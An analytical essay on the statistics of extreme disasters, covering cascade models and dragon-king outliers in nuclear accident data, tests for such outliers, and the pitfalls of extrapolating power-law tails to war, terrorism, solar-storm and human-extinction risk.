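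If the multiplier Λ varies between failures, α is the value at which β times the average of Λ^α equals 1. Suppose β is still 0.2, but half the failures leave the damage unchanged and the other half multiply it by 100. The geometric average growth per failure is still tenfold, but the uneven growth makes the tail heavier, lowering α from 0.70 to 0.48.

Whether the average damage is finite depends on βΛ. Each further stage is β times as likely as the one before and Λ times as damaging, so it contributes βΛ times as much to the average. In the simplest version, the average is S₀(1 − β)/(1 − βΛ) if βΛ is below 1, and infinite otherwise. The table shows what happens near this boundary when Λ is 10.

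| Chance β that a barrier fails | α | Average damage | Accidents that grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.30 | 1.9 S₀ | 1 in 64 million |
| 0.09 | 1.05 | 9.1 S₀ | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 0.099 | 1.00 | 90 S₀ | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | infinite | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | infinite | 1 in 16,000 |

Increasing β from 0.09 to 0.10 raises the average damage from nine times the initial damage to infinity. Engineers cannot measure a barrier's reliability that precisely. But the same change makes an accident that multiplies the initial damage a millionfold only about twice as common, so the frequency of accidents of a given size is much easier to estimate than the average damage.

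Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to both the accident record and the loss curve that American engineers had derived by probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). The PSA curve gave β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.05, which implies an α of 2.2. The accident record gave β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which implies an α of 0.54, with an uncertainty wide enough to include the 0.7 they had measured directly. From the PSA fit to the accident fit, the chance that a barrier holds halves, from 10% to 5%, and the growth per failure doubles, from 5% to 10%. They conclude that underestimating β and Λ by only 5% was enough to make PSA miss the largest losses, but that percentage understates the error.

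The good fit does not show that nuclear accidents grow this way. With Λ at 1.10, damage needs about 24 stages to grow tenfold. A reactor has only a handful of barriers, so the fitted stages cannot be actual barriers. Sornette and colleagues describe the model as a coarse average of many possible accident paths. Accident sizes also determine only the ratio of ln(1/β) to ln Λ. For example, a β of 0.2 with tenfold growth per stage and a β of 0.935 with 10% growth per stage both give an α of 0.70. Heavy tails can also arise without a cascade, as they do in air crashes because aircraft vary in size. To test the mechanism, investigators would have to record how individual accidents developed, including how often each barrier held.

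The model also assumes that β and Λ stay the same however bad the accident has become. But β could be 0.2 for the first three barriers and 0.8 for the rest, perhaps because the accident has by then cut off the power or driven out the operators. The curve would be the same as before up to thousandfold growth, so the record of smaller accidents would not show the change. Yet one accident in 244 would grow a millionfold, 64 times as many as the original curve predicts.

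### What counts as a dragon-king

The physicist Didier Sornette coined the term "dragon-king" for events like these. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes exceed what the power law for their subjects' wealth would allow, and "dragon" to an animal unlike any other. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* describes dragon-kings as "meaningful outliers" that differ from smaller events both statistically and in how they arise. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) defines them as extreme events from a different population than the rest, and attributes them to amplifying mechanisms that may not be fully active in the other events. A dragon-king must therefore be larger than the curve for the other events would predict, and a mechanism of its own must have made it so.

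The clearest examples come from laboratories. When a composite material is under steady stress, the energies of its small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. Osorio and colleagues gave rats a drug that increases the excitation passing between neurons. At low doses, in 9 rats, seizure energies followed a power law. At the highest tolerable dose, in 19 rats, there was also an excess of very large seizures. This is good evidence for a mechanism because the researchers themselves changed the strength of the coupling between neurons. The result fits a general theory that many parts that each build up and release stress begin to act in unison when they are strongly linked.

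An event can be far larger than all the others without being a dragon-king. In a power law with an α of 0.55, the largest event is at least ten times the size of the second largest 28% of the time, no matter how many events there are. In the data of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, the Fukushima accident cost about five times as much as Chernobyl, and the same power law produces a ratio at least that large 40% of the time.

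Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for a rare, high-impact event that takes people by surprise. Sornette applies it to the extreme events of an ordinary power law, which have the same causes as small events and so give no sign of how large they will become. But surprise depends on what people expected, so a dragon-king can also surprise everyone.

A dragon-king is a real event and may be the most important one in the record, but statisticians often remove outliers on the assumption that they are errors. In practice, dragon-kings and recording errors can be hard to tell apart. For example, one of the three proposed dragon-kings in the nuclear cost data is the $15.5 billion entry for Tsuruga, which seems to reflect the cost of a failed reactor project more than that of a sodium fire.

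Some events produced by a distinct mechanism are not outliers in the size distribution. According to Sornette and Ouillon, the sizes of rain events worldwide follow a power law that falls off at the largest sizes, because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Hurricanes, which draw energy from the warm sea and can sustain themselves for weeks, account for most of the largest rain events. They make the tail much heavier but do not rise above the power law, so a test for points above a fitted line would not detect them.

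### Warning signs

If a large accident starts like a small one and differs only in failing to stop, its final size cannot be predicted from its early stages. A separate mechanism for the largest events might produce warning signs, and *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* argues on these grounds that dragon-kings are partly predictable. Many systems change abruptly when a slowly changing condition passes a critical point. As they approach that point, they tend to recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more widely.

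The best engineering example of predicting a failure is the carbon-composite pressure tank used in rockets. Engineers raise the pressure and record the sounds of small cracks, which become more frequent in a pattern that indicates when the tank will burst. The European aerospace industry uses this method routinely. But engineers can test many similar tanks under controlled conditions, which nobody can do with dams or reactors.

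Janczura and Weron call the claim of predictability controversial because identifying a dragon-king afterwards is much easier than recognising what is about to trigger one. They do note that forecasts of electricity price spikes improve when they include spare generating capacity. Sornette and Ouillon accept that some dragon-kings may occur at random times, so that only their average frequency can be estimated. An outside shock can also produce an outlier. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) examined single-day falls in share indices and found that the largest outliers in five European markets coincided with the London bombings of 7 July 2005, which no pattern in share prices could have predicted.

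### How the tests work

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) proposed two tests that can be applied to a few dozen events. Both start by taking logarithms, which turns a power law into an exponential distribution.

The DK-test ranks events by size and measures the gaps between the logarithms of successive sizes. These gaps widen towards the top, so the test multiplies the gap below the largest event by 1, the gap below the second largest by 2, and so on. If all the events come from one power law, these weighted gaps have the same average, whatever the value of α. The test divides the average of the top r weighted gaps by the average of the others. Under the same assumption, this ratio follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. Pisarenko and Sornette count any p-value below 0.1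 as a detection.

In the invented record of accidents that killed 12, 15, 20, 40, 100 and 600 people, with a threshold of 10, the ratio for the largest accident is 1.2 and the p-value is 0.33. That accident killed six times as many people as any other, but by this test it is not an outlier. The p-value would fall to 0.1 only if it had killed about 7,000 people, 70 times the next toll. With so few events, the test can detect only very large departures from the curve.

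The U-test fits the power law without using the exact sizes of the suspected outliers, only the fact that they are larger than the rest. It then calculates, for each rank, the chance that the fitted curve would produce an event at least as large as the one observed. For the accident with 600 deaths, this gives a p-value of 0.31. The U-test treats the fitted exponent as exact, so its p-values for the largest events tend to be slightly too low in short records.

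Outliers of similar size can hide one another because the gaps between them are small, a problem called masking. In the opposite error, swamping, one true outlier makes the ordinary events tested alongside it look extreme. A mixture model avoids masking by fitting an exponential curve to most of the logarithms of event sizes and a bell curve to a possible cluster at the top. A likelihood ratio test then checks whether this combination fits much better than the exponential alone.

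Wheatley and Sornette set these and other tests to raise false alarms 10% of the time and ran them on thousands of simulated records. In records of 15 events with no outliers, the mixture model raised a false alarm in 16%. When three events were placed in a tight cluster at the top, the mixture model detected the cluster in 93% of the records, and the other tests in 4% to 43%. A single outlier was much harder to detect. With an α of 1, even the best tests missed an event 55 times the threshold in 70% of the records.

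A wrong baseline curve causes worse errors. Wheatley and Sornette also simulated records of 30 events, again with no outliers, from a distribution with a heavier tail than the outlier tests assume. Even a powerful test of the curve's shape missed the mismatch half the time, and the outlier tests falsely reported outliers in 30% to 50% of the records.

The result also depends on how many events the analyst includes. Pisarenko and Sornette found no dragon-kings among German cities when they fitted a power law to the 55 largest. When they used only the 15 largest and left the top four out of the fit, α rose from 1.3 to 4.5 and all four qualified as dragon-kings, with p-values of 0.003 or less. For American urban areas, a fit to the 39 largest gave no dragon-kings, but after looking at the plot they tried the 14 largest, and New York, Los Angeles and Chicago qualified. They concluded that it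 might be best to call an event a dragon-king only relative to the events it is compared with. This definition is reasonable for cities but makes the label much less useful for forecasting disasters.

### The nuclear evidence

The strongest statistical evidence for dragon-kings among technological disasters comes from radiation releases, measured on the logarithmic NAMS scale. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* considers the 15 releases above magnitude 3.5. Four of them form a cluster above the next largest, which is 5.2: the 1957 Kyshtym accident in the Soviet Union (7.3), Fukushima (7.5), Three Mile Island (7.9) and Chernobyl (8.0). A mixture model fitted the 15 releases better than a single exponential (p = 0.04) and gave each of the four at least a 94% probability of belonging to the separate cluster.

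The curve fitted to the other releases implies that about one of the 15 should have reached 7.3, but four did. However, the curve's exponent is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.3, and lowering it by one standard error raises the expected number to three.

Wheatley and Sornette tested the same releases again. The mixture model gave the same fitted values but a p-value of 0.01, which rose to 0.06 when they included the top 20 releases. The DK-test gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.33 for the two samples, and a test that works inwards from the largest event found no outliers in either. They trust the mixture model because it is the best method for finding tight clusters. Their simulations support this, but they could only know the method was appropriate after seeing that the four points were clustered.

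Three Mile Island's place in the group is questionable, since Sornette and colleagues had not counted it as a large release. NAMS ranks it just below Chernobyl because the scale adds up the radioactivity of every substance released, regardless of how dangerous each one is. Most of the radioactivity from Three Mile Island came from noble gases such as xenon, which disperse in the air and do not build up in the body or in soil. By widely cited estimates, the accident released at most 480,000 terabecquerels of these gases and less than one terabecquerel of iodine-131. The gases alone would score 7.0, lower than the listed 7.9 but still in the extreme group. The iodine alone would score about 1, far below the threshold for the test. Whether the accident belongs in the extreme group therefore depends on whether releases are measured by total radioactivity or by harm.

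The four accidents also have little in common physically. Kyshtym was an explosion in a waste tank at a nuclear weapons plant. At Chernobyl the chain reaction ran out of control, and at Fukushima a tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* suggests that a cascade of failures makes an accident uncontrollable beyond about magnitude 5, but it does not show that this happened in each case. The mechanism therefore remains a conjecture, even if the cluster meets the statistical half of the definition.

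For costs since 1980, the proposed dragon-kings are Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga. The DK-test gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11 as the threshold varied from $20 million to $300 million. The published figures are enough to reproduce this result. The drop from Tsuruga, at $15.5 billion, to the next event, a 1985 accident in Alabama, at $2.1 billion, accounts for two thirds of the top weighted gaps. Removing Tsuruga does not weaken the case, because it widens the gap below Chernobyl and lowers the p-value to about 0.07. Keeping Tsuruga but replacing Chernobyl's cost of $32 billion with the later estimate of $259 billion lowers the p-value to about 0.04.

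These p-values are too low because they were calculated as if the number of outliers had been fixed in advance. Wheatley and Sornette calculated the correction needed when a test can select any number of outliers up to five in a sample of 15. To keep the overall false positive rate at 10%, they had to lower the p-value threshold for each individual test from 0.1 to between 0.025 and 0.06. The published cost results would not meet this stricter threshold, and even the version with the higher cost for Chernobyl would be borderline.

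Wheatley and Sornette applied the DK-test to only the 18 costliest events, got a p-value of 0.05, and concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. But they restricted the sample because the plotted curve had a kink at about the twentieth event, so this choice too was made after seeing the data. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* is more cautious about costs. It notes that the largest losses still seem to follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, and models them with a second, heavier-tailed power law instead of treating them as a separate cluster.

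### Outliers or a badly chosen curve

Janczura and Weron argue that many apparent dragon-kings result from fitting the wrong curve. In their test, they fit a power law or another curve to the upper tail of the data, draw a 95% confidence band around it, and treat any observation outside the band as a candidate dragon-king. They usually fit the largest 10% of observations but leave out the top 1%, so that the suspected outliers do not influence the fit.

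Janczura and Weron applied it to 1,543 falls in the NASDAQ share index between 1971 and 2000, each measured from a local peak to the next low. Johansen and Sornette had earlier fitted a stretched exponential to all such falls and found that the largest were outliers. When Janczura and Weron repeated this fit, almost all of the largest 10% lay outside the band, but none did when they fitted the same type of curve to the tail instead. As with the US catastrophe losses, the result depended on which events were fitted. Janczura and Weron concluded that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature".

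Sornette and Ouillon reply that there should be no outliers within the tail if the whole tail consists of dragon-kings. They take the test to confirm that share prices have two regimes, one for the smallest 90% of falls and another for the largest 10%. This position is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "dragon-king". About 150 of the 1,543 falls would then qualify, and any curve that fits small events well and large ones badly would produce a similar group. Only evidence of a different mechanism could distinguish a second regime from a poor choice of curve.

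Janczura and Weron do find outliers in some data. In New South Wales, electricity prices had outliers at nearly every daytime hour. In Germany, extreme late-afternoon prices stayed close to the power law, and only some night hours, particularly 4 a.m., had outliers. At that time, wind farms can generate more power than is needed, and prices can fall far below zero. The German night prices are a more convincing case than the share prices because the statistical anomaly has a plausible physical cause.

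Sornette and Ouillon also report two warnings from the seismologists Main and Naylor. First, a power law often produces a wide gap below its largest event by chance. Second, anyone who searches many records will find some such gaps, so testing only the most striking case exaggerates its significance. The second warning also applies to nuclear accidents, because interest in their tail grew largely as a result of the same extreme events that researchers then tested.

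Another possibility is that the record mixes several types of event. In December 1999, a weather station on the coast of Venezuela recorded 120, 410 and 290 millimetres of rain on three successive days. The highest daily total since 1961 had been 140 millimetres. Süveges and Davison found that the station's heavy rainfall came in three types. Two last a single day and have a maximum size. The third, which includes the 1999 storm, consists of long wet spells and has a heavy tail. Sornette and Ouillon count the storm as a dragon-king, but it could equally be an unusually large member of a rare type.

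If the largest events belong to a rare type that also includes smaller ones, a forecaster can separate the types and fit a curve to each. That approach fails if the largest events come from a mechanism that operates only above a certain size, because there are no smaller examples of it. For nuclear accidents, one could in principle separate waste explosions, equipment failures and natural disasters that hit several reactors at once, but each group would contain very few large releases.

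Combining records from different periods can also create false outliers. Wheatley and Sornette tested 14 epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people against a curve fitted to outbreaks since 1960. Thirteen of the 14 happened before 1960, and they note that sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have since largely eliminated such epidemics, so the test may only have detected that change. Sornette and Ouillon recognise the same problem in a claim about extreme floods on the Colorado River. The claim combined 42 years of measurements with a flood from 1884 and another from more than a thousand years ago, although a longer period would be expected to contain larger floods.

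### The effect on extrapolation

If dragon-kings are real, extending a curve fitted to smaller accidents understates the frequency of the largest ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* estimates the effect for nuclear power by comparing a single power law, with an α of 0.55, to one whose α drops to 0.4 above $1.1 billion. At a rate of 0.003 costly accidents per reactor per year, the annual worldwide loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded rises from $116 billion to $332 billion. The chance that a year's losses match or exceed the cost of Fukushima rises only from 0.8% to 1.3%, and the loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded hardly changes.

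The correction is very uncertain because the exponent of 0.4 comes from only five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19. For an accident a hundred times as costly as Fukushima, the heavier tail gives a frequency about four times that of the single power law. Varying the exponent by one standard error in either direction gives multiples from 0.7 to 26. The hundreds of smaller accidents on record cannot narrow this range because they are assumed to have arisen in a different way.

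A theory of special large events does not always raise the estimate. Seismologists have a similar theory, the characteristic earthquake, in which each fault tends to produce large earthquakes of a typical size. According to Sornette and Ouillon, hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan relied on this idea and treated a magnitude 9 earthquake as essentially impossible. One occurred in March 2011 and caused the tsunami that struck Fukushima. To correct a fitted curve for dragon-kings, an analyst needs to know at what size the additional mechanism takes over, how often it does so and what eventually stops it. This knowledge has to come from the physics and engineering of the system instead of its record of smaller accidents.

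## Extending a fitted tail to global catastrophe

The argument's second premise is that a fitted curve still holds beyond the largest recorded event, up to global scale. The cost curve for nuclear accidents is a good test case because its tail is very heavy and engineers know a good deal about what a reactor accident can do.

### A $100 trillion nuclear accident

The curve in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* has an α of 0.55 and a threshold of $20 million, which about one accident a year exceeds. A loss of $100 trillion would be roughly a year's output of the whole world economy. That is 600 times the cost of Fukushima and five million times the threshold, so the survival function gives

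P(X ≥ $100 trillion) = 5,000,000^(−0.55) ≈ 0.0002.

About 2 in 10,000 accidents above the threshold would therefore cost $100 trillion or more. With one accident above the threshold a year, a loss that large has a return period of about 4,800 years and a 1% chance of occurring in the next fifty years.

The preprint gives α a standard error of 0.15, from a fit to accidents that cost between $20 million and $1.1 billion. With an α of 0.40 the chance per accident rises to 2 in 1,000, and with an α of 0.70 it falls to 2 in 100,000. An error of δ in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of (x/threshold)^δ. For an error of 0.15, this is 5,000,000^0.15, or about 10. The standard error for all 59 accidents since 1980 is 0.07, which changes the estimate by a factor of only 3.

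Most of this error is already present within the range of recorded disasters. Changing α by 0.15 changes the estimate by a factor of 3.9 at Fukushima's cost, and extending the tail to $100 trillion multiplies that factor by only 2.6. If sampling error were the only problem, an estimate at $100 trillion would be little worse than one at Fukushima's cost.

The bigger problem is that a reactor accident may be unable to destroy $100 trillion. The formula ignores how much there is to lose, and implies that 6 in 100,000 accidents cost at least $1 quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world by most estimates. The preprint's worst case is an accident that makes New York or Zurich uninhabitable, with losses of up to tens of trillions of dollars. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, and fallout thins as it spreads, so it is hard to see how one accident could empty several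 cities of that size.

Indirect costs would not easily raise the total to $100 trillion. If an accident led every country to shut its reactors, replacing the roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours they generate each year would cost $2.7 trillion over ten years, at $100 per megawatt-hour. The total would reach $100 trillion only if the accident set off something much worse than itself, such as a long worldwide depression.

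If an accident can cost at most $30 trillion, the true chance of a $100 trillion loss is zero, which is below the range of 2 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000. This limit would not show up in the accident record, because the costliest accident so far reached less than 1% of it.

### Cut-offs and expected loss

With α below 1, the average loss also depends on the cut-off. If L is the threshold and H the cut-off, the average loss per accident is

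E[X] = (α / (1 − α)) × (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α)) / (L^(−α) − H^(−α)).

When H is far above L, the average grows in proportion to H^(1−α). At an α of 0.55, a cut-off ten times higher makes the average 2.8 times larger. The table gives the expected yearly loss for all the world's reactors, assuming one accident a year. The right-hand column uses the preprint's heavier-tailed curve for dragon-kings.

| Largest possible loss | α = 0.55 throughout | α = 0.4 above $1.1 billion |
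|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's cost, $166 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 10 times Fukushima | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 100 times Fukushima | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | $25 billion | $59 billion |

In the preprint, the expected loss rises from about $1.5 billion to $5.5 billion when the cut-off increases from Fukushima's cost to ten times that amount. The table lists these figures for the single power law, but its row labels appear to be swapped, because the formula gives these figures only for the heavier-tailed curve.

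If losses follow a single power law up to a cut-off of $100 trillion, accidents costlier than Fukushima account for 94% of the expected loss. The accident record provides almost no evidence about accidents that large, so an estimated expected loss of $25 billion a year mostly reflects the analyst's choice of cut-off.

The formula also gives losses above the cut-off zero probability and spreads their probability over the smaller losses. This is correct if the cut-off is a physical limit on damage, but not if it is the limit of an insurance contract, and the preprint treats the two alike. An insurer with a limit of $166 billion still pays $166 billion when the damage is greater. Counting each of these larger losses as $166 billion raises the average under the single power law from $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

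### Deaths and the size of humanity

Deaths have a much better-defined cut-off than costs. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use that cut-off to estimate the average toll of large wars. They collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the tolls to a world population of 7.2 billion. After scaling, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, which may have killed 13 million people, counts as about 390 million deaths.

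A power law has no upper limit, so Cirillo and Taleb stretch the data until they have none either. They replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the threshold and H the world population. Small tolls hardly change. A war that kills 1% of humanity, or 72 million people, becomes 72.4 million. But half of humanity becomes 5 billion, 99% becomes 33 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched tolls and then convert the result back into actual deaths.

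For conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the shape parameter ξ was 1.59 (α = 0.63). The estimated average toll was 36.9 million, about twice the 17.7 million average of the recorded conflicts. Samples from such a distribution usually contain too few of the largest events to show its true average. Raising the cap on deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the estimate only to 40.4 million. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo describes war deaths as having an "only apparently infinite" mean and warns against naive extrapolation.

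The method works well for averages but not for estimating the probability of extinction, and Cirillo and Taleb do not use their curve for that. The fitted curve implies that 7 in 10,000 conflicts above the threshold kill at least 99% of humanity, and that 3 in 10,000 leave fewer than a hundred people alive. About 40% of the wars that killed at least 99% of people would therefore kill nearly everyone else too. No evidence from past wars supports this figure, which results from the choice of a logarithm to stretch the data.

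### Terrorism and war

Extending the curve for terrorist attacks to eight billion deaths gives a chance of extinction of about 3 in a billion over 50 years. This assumes an α of 1.3 and about 25 attacks a year that kill ten or more people, the average rate between 1968 and 2007. With the best estimate of α, 1.4, the chance is 0.4 in a billion. Both results depend on extrapolating to nearly three million times the toll of the 2001 attack on New York, the deadliest in the data.

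Both figures are low, but they depend on which attacks the record includes. Nearly all of the recorded attackers used guns, bombs or fire. A terrorist group could not build enough bombs to kill billions of people, but a pathogen might kill that many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used an exponent from chemical and biological attacks alone and estimated an annual risk of 1.4 in a million. Over 50 years, that amounts to 70 in a million, more than 20,000 times the estimate of 3 in a billion. Neither set of attacks includes one that resembles the event in question.

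For wars, the exponent is much lower. The Mershon Center at Braumoeller's university reports his estimate that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War. His power law gives a 0.5% chance that a war becomes twice as deadly as the Second World War. If a new war begins every two years, the chance of at least one that deadly by the end of the century is about 18%. The same curve, extended to eight billion battle deaths, gives a 1.2% chance of extinction over the same period.

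Estimating the probability of a war twice as deadly as the Second World War requires extending the fitted curve only slightly beyond the record. Eight billion battle deaths, about the world's population, would be nearly 500 times the roughly 17 million in the war data for that conflict. Extinction would take fewer battle deaths because civilians would die too, but a war also needs people to fight it and might stop long before they were all dead.

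In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo measured conflict deaths in each year from 1400 to 2000 as a share of the world's population. He fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of those years, in which conflicts killed at least about 0.2% of humanity. Across the curves, the estimated annual extinction risk had a median of zero, a mean of 0.6% and a 95th percentile of 5%.

Grilo rejects the 5% annual risk because it would have given humanity only a 4 in 100 trillion chance of surviving the 601 years in his data. This is a good reason to discard the curves that imply the highest risks. Even the mean of 0.6% a year would have given humanity only about a 3% chance of lasting that long. But we cannot use humanity's survival to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from no risk, because survival is likely under both.

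Grilo then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. Using nearly half of all the years gave an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000, and using the worst 32 gave 9 in a trillion. He prefers the lower figure because the worst years should be the best guide to extinction, and because deaths are capped, so the curve must eventually bend downwards.

The 32 years are weaker evidence than 32 independent points would be, because most of them probably come from one war. The worst years in Grilo's data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, which spanned parts of 31 calendar years. Grilo also had to correct for missing records, using an estimate that the historian who compiled the data called little better than a wild guess. The correction multiplies recorded deaths around 1630 by about twelve. Without it, the worst years are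 those of the two world wars. A steep slope through these points may reflect only how historians divided one long war's deaths among its years.

### Solar storms

Fitted curves can disagree widely even when extended only a short distance beyond the data. Eruptions on the sun can cause geomagnetic storms, which are severe disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can lead to blackouts. The largest known storm, the Carrington event of 1859, reached an estimated 850 nanotesla on the usual index. The largest since continuous records began in 1957 reached 589 nanotesla, in March 1989.

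Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, used 373 storms above 100 nanotesla to estimate the chance of another Carrington event. A power law gave 17.6% per decade, close to Peter Riley's 2012 estimate of 12%, while a generalised Pareto distribution gave 0.33%. The two distributions gave results that differed by a factor of about fifty, even though the Carrington event was only 1.4 times as strong as the storm of 1989.

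The curves disagree because moderate storms dominate the power law fit. On logarithmic axes the data follow a straight line up to about 300 nanotesla and then bend downwards, so the power law overestimates the number of strong storms even within the record. Roodman preferred the generalised Pareto because it fitted the strongest storms better. He also noted that a Carrington event did happen in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, although a probability of 0.33% per decade implies less than a 7% chance of one in that time.

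Roodman later found that his methods had assumed a larger sample than he had. In Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, he raised his estimate to 0.70% per decade. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval rose from 4.0% to 11.6%, almost as high as Riley's figure. The better curve therefore gave a much lower best estimate than Riley's but did not rule Riley's out.

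Switching from an ordinary Pareto to the more flexible generalised Pareto does not always lower the estimated risk, so it cannot be relied on to prevent exaggeration. In Grilo's data, the generalised Pareto gave an annual chance of extinction of 0.035%, while an ordinary Pareto fitted to the same years gave a negligible chance.

### The case for extrapolating

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson makes a case for extrapolation that does not require the curve to be accurate. He treats the power law as a reference case. Anyone who thinks very large disasters are rarer or more common than the curve implies should worry correspondingly less or more than the calculation suggests.

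Hanson mainly argues that a society willing to spend money on preventing small wars should spend far more on preventing enormous ones. He cites published exponents (α) of 1.4 for deaths from terrorism and tornadoes, 0.58 for hurricanes, and 0.41 for wars and earthquakes. At an α of 0.41, each tenfold range of event sizes contributes about four times as much expected harm as the range below it. If the distribution for wars held all the way up to human extinction, wars that killed more than a tenth of the people alive would account for about three quarters of all expected war deaths.

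The argument is sound if the exponent stays below 1 up to global scale. Even if there is only a one in ten chance that the curve for wars continues that far, wars that kill over a tenth of humanity would still account for more than a fifth of expected deaths. But the argument does not apply to hazards with a physical limit. Hanson's list includes earthquakes, and no earthquake can shake the whole world at once.

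Extinction requires a further assumption about who survives. Hanson compares two ways of ending the curve, where S is the strength of a disaster, T the population and D the number of deaths. With a hard cut-off, D equals S until S reaches T, at which point everyone dies. (His 2007 draft prints a maximum in this formula where it needs a minimum.) With a soft cut-off,

1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

Under the soft cut-off, a disaster of strength T kills half the population and one of strength 99T kills 99%, because the survivors are the hardest to kill. Hanson assumes that humanity needs a hundred survivors living near one another. With a curve based on war deaths, the hard cut-off gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. The soft cut-off gives a 1 in 500,000 chance of fewer than a hundred survivors.

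These two versions agree almost exactly on every war in the record but differ 500-fold on extinction. Cirillo and Taleb's logarithmic formula gives a third curve. To leave a hundred survivors out of 7.2 billion, a disaster would need a strength of 18 times the population under their formula and 72 million times under Hanson's soft cut-off. Evidence about stockpiles, remote communities and how people differ in their resistance to disease might help to choose between these formulas, but data on past wars cannot.

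Clauset and Woodard defend a more limited extrapolation, from smaller attacks to one as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York, and they include the uncertainty in the fit in their estimates. They report the estimate from each fitted curve separately, because an average could look more precise than it is. Using only attacks from before 2001 gave a similar result, so an analyst in 2000 could have learned that an attack on this scale was a serious possibility.

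They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, close to the 2007 level, the three curves gave a 19% to 46% chance of at least one as deadly as New York's. At 400 attacks a year the range was 4% to 12%, and at 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack in that decade killed as many people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's massacre of military cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, which killed an estimated 1,100 to 1,700 people. One decade is too short to test the forecasts, but that massacre was two or three times as deadly as any attack in their data except New York's, and such events are to be expected if the tail is heavy.

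Some critics suggested more flexible curves. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, reply that these can overfit, especially when a high threshold leaves few events. They also argue that the power law deserves some priority because it is the only candidate with a published mechanism for terrorist attacks. One proposed mechanism, similar to the barrier model of nuclear accidents, is that longer planning makes an attack deadlier but gives the authorities more time to discover it.

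A mechanism is a better reason to extend a fitted curve than a good fit is, but it also applies only over a limited range of severities. More planning might turn a bomb that kills ten people into one that kills a thousand, but killing a billion would require a different technology, with different obstacles and a different chance of the plot being discovered.

### Errors, changes and missing mechanisms

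A natural way to account for error in the exponent is to average the chance of a loss over the exponent's possible values. If errors in the nuclear α follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average chance of a $100 trillion loss is nearly 3 in 1,000 per accident, about 13 times the chance given by the best estimate. The average is higher because a low exponent raises the chance by far more than a high one reduces it. But most of that average comes from exponents more than two standard errors below the best estimate, where the shape of the bell curve is a guess. Averaging is still the right procedure for forecasting losses close to those already recorded, where it has a smaller effect, raising the chance of a loss as large as Fukushima's about two and a half times.

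Doubt about the choice of curve is a reason not to take very low estimates at face value. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident in Grilo's figure of 9 in a trillion and gives a 1% chance to the generalised Pareto, which puts the annual risk at 0.035%. The combined risk is 3.5 in a million, almost 400,000 times Grilo's figure. To get a result near 9 in a trillion, the analyst would have to be all but certain that every heavier-tailed curve is wrong, and 601 years of patchy records cannot justify that. The records don't justify the 1% either, so the result mostly reflects how much weight the analyst gives to curves that the data cannot distinguish.

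*Extreme geomagnetic storms*, another forecast of a Carrington-sized event, fits both a power law and a lognormal and estimates the uncertainty in each. Comparing the two shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. This approach is practical when there are few candidate curves and the forecast event is close in size to those in the data. For a global catastrophe, the range of estimates may be too wide to be useful.

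All these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. Clauset and Woodard write that it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense over very long periods, since technology, population and politics all change. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war in ancient Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas a war today could spread across the world. No conflict in their data killed more than 19% of humanity, but for most of the period this may reflect the reach of armies more than any limit on how far wars escalate. Grilo answers that weapons also improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without producing a tail heavy enough to threaten extinction, which is some evidence against a simple link between better weapons and deadlier wars. But no war in those years involved an exchange of nuclear weapons, so the record provides no direct evidence of how deadly one would be.

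The decades since 1945 do not settle whether large wars have become less likely. In Cirillo and Taleb's unscaled data, conflicts with at least five million deaths began 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 52%. Braumoeller argued that the distribution of war sizes has not changed since 1816. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls his case weak because it rests on failing to find a difference between the slopes before and after the Second World War. With so few large wars, a test could easily miss a real change.

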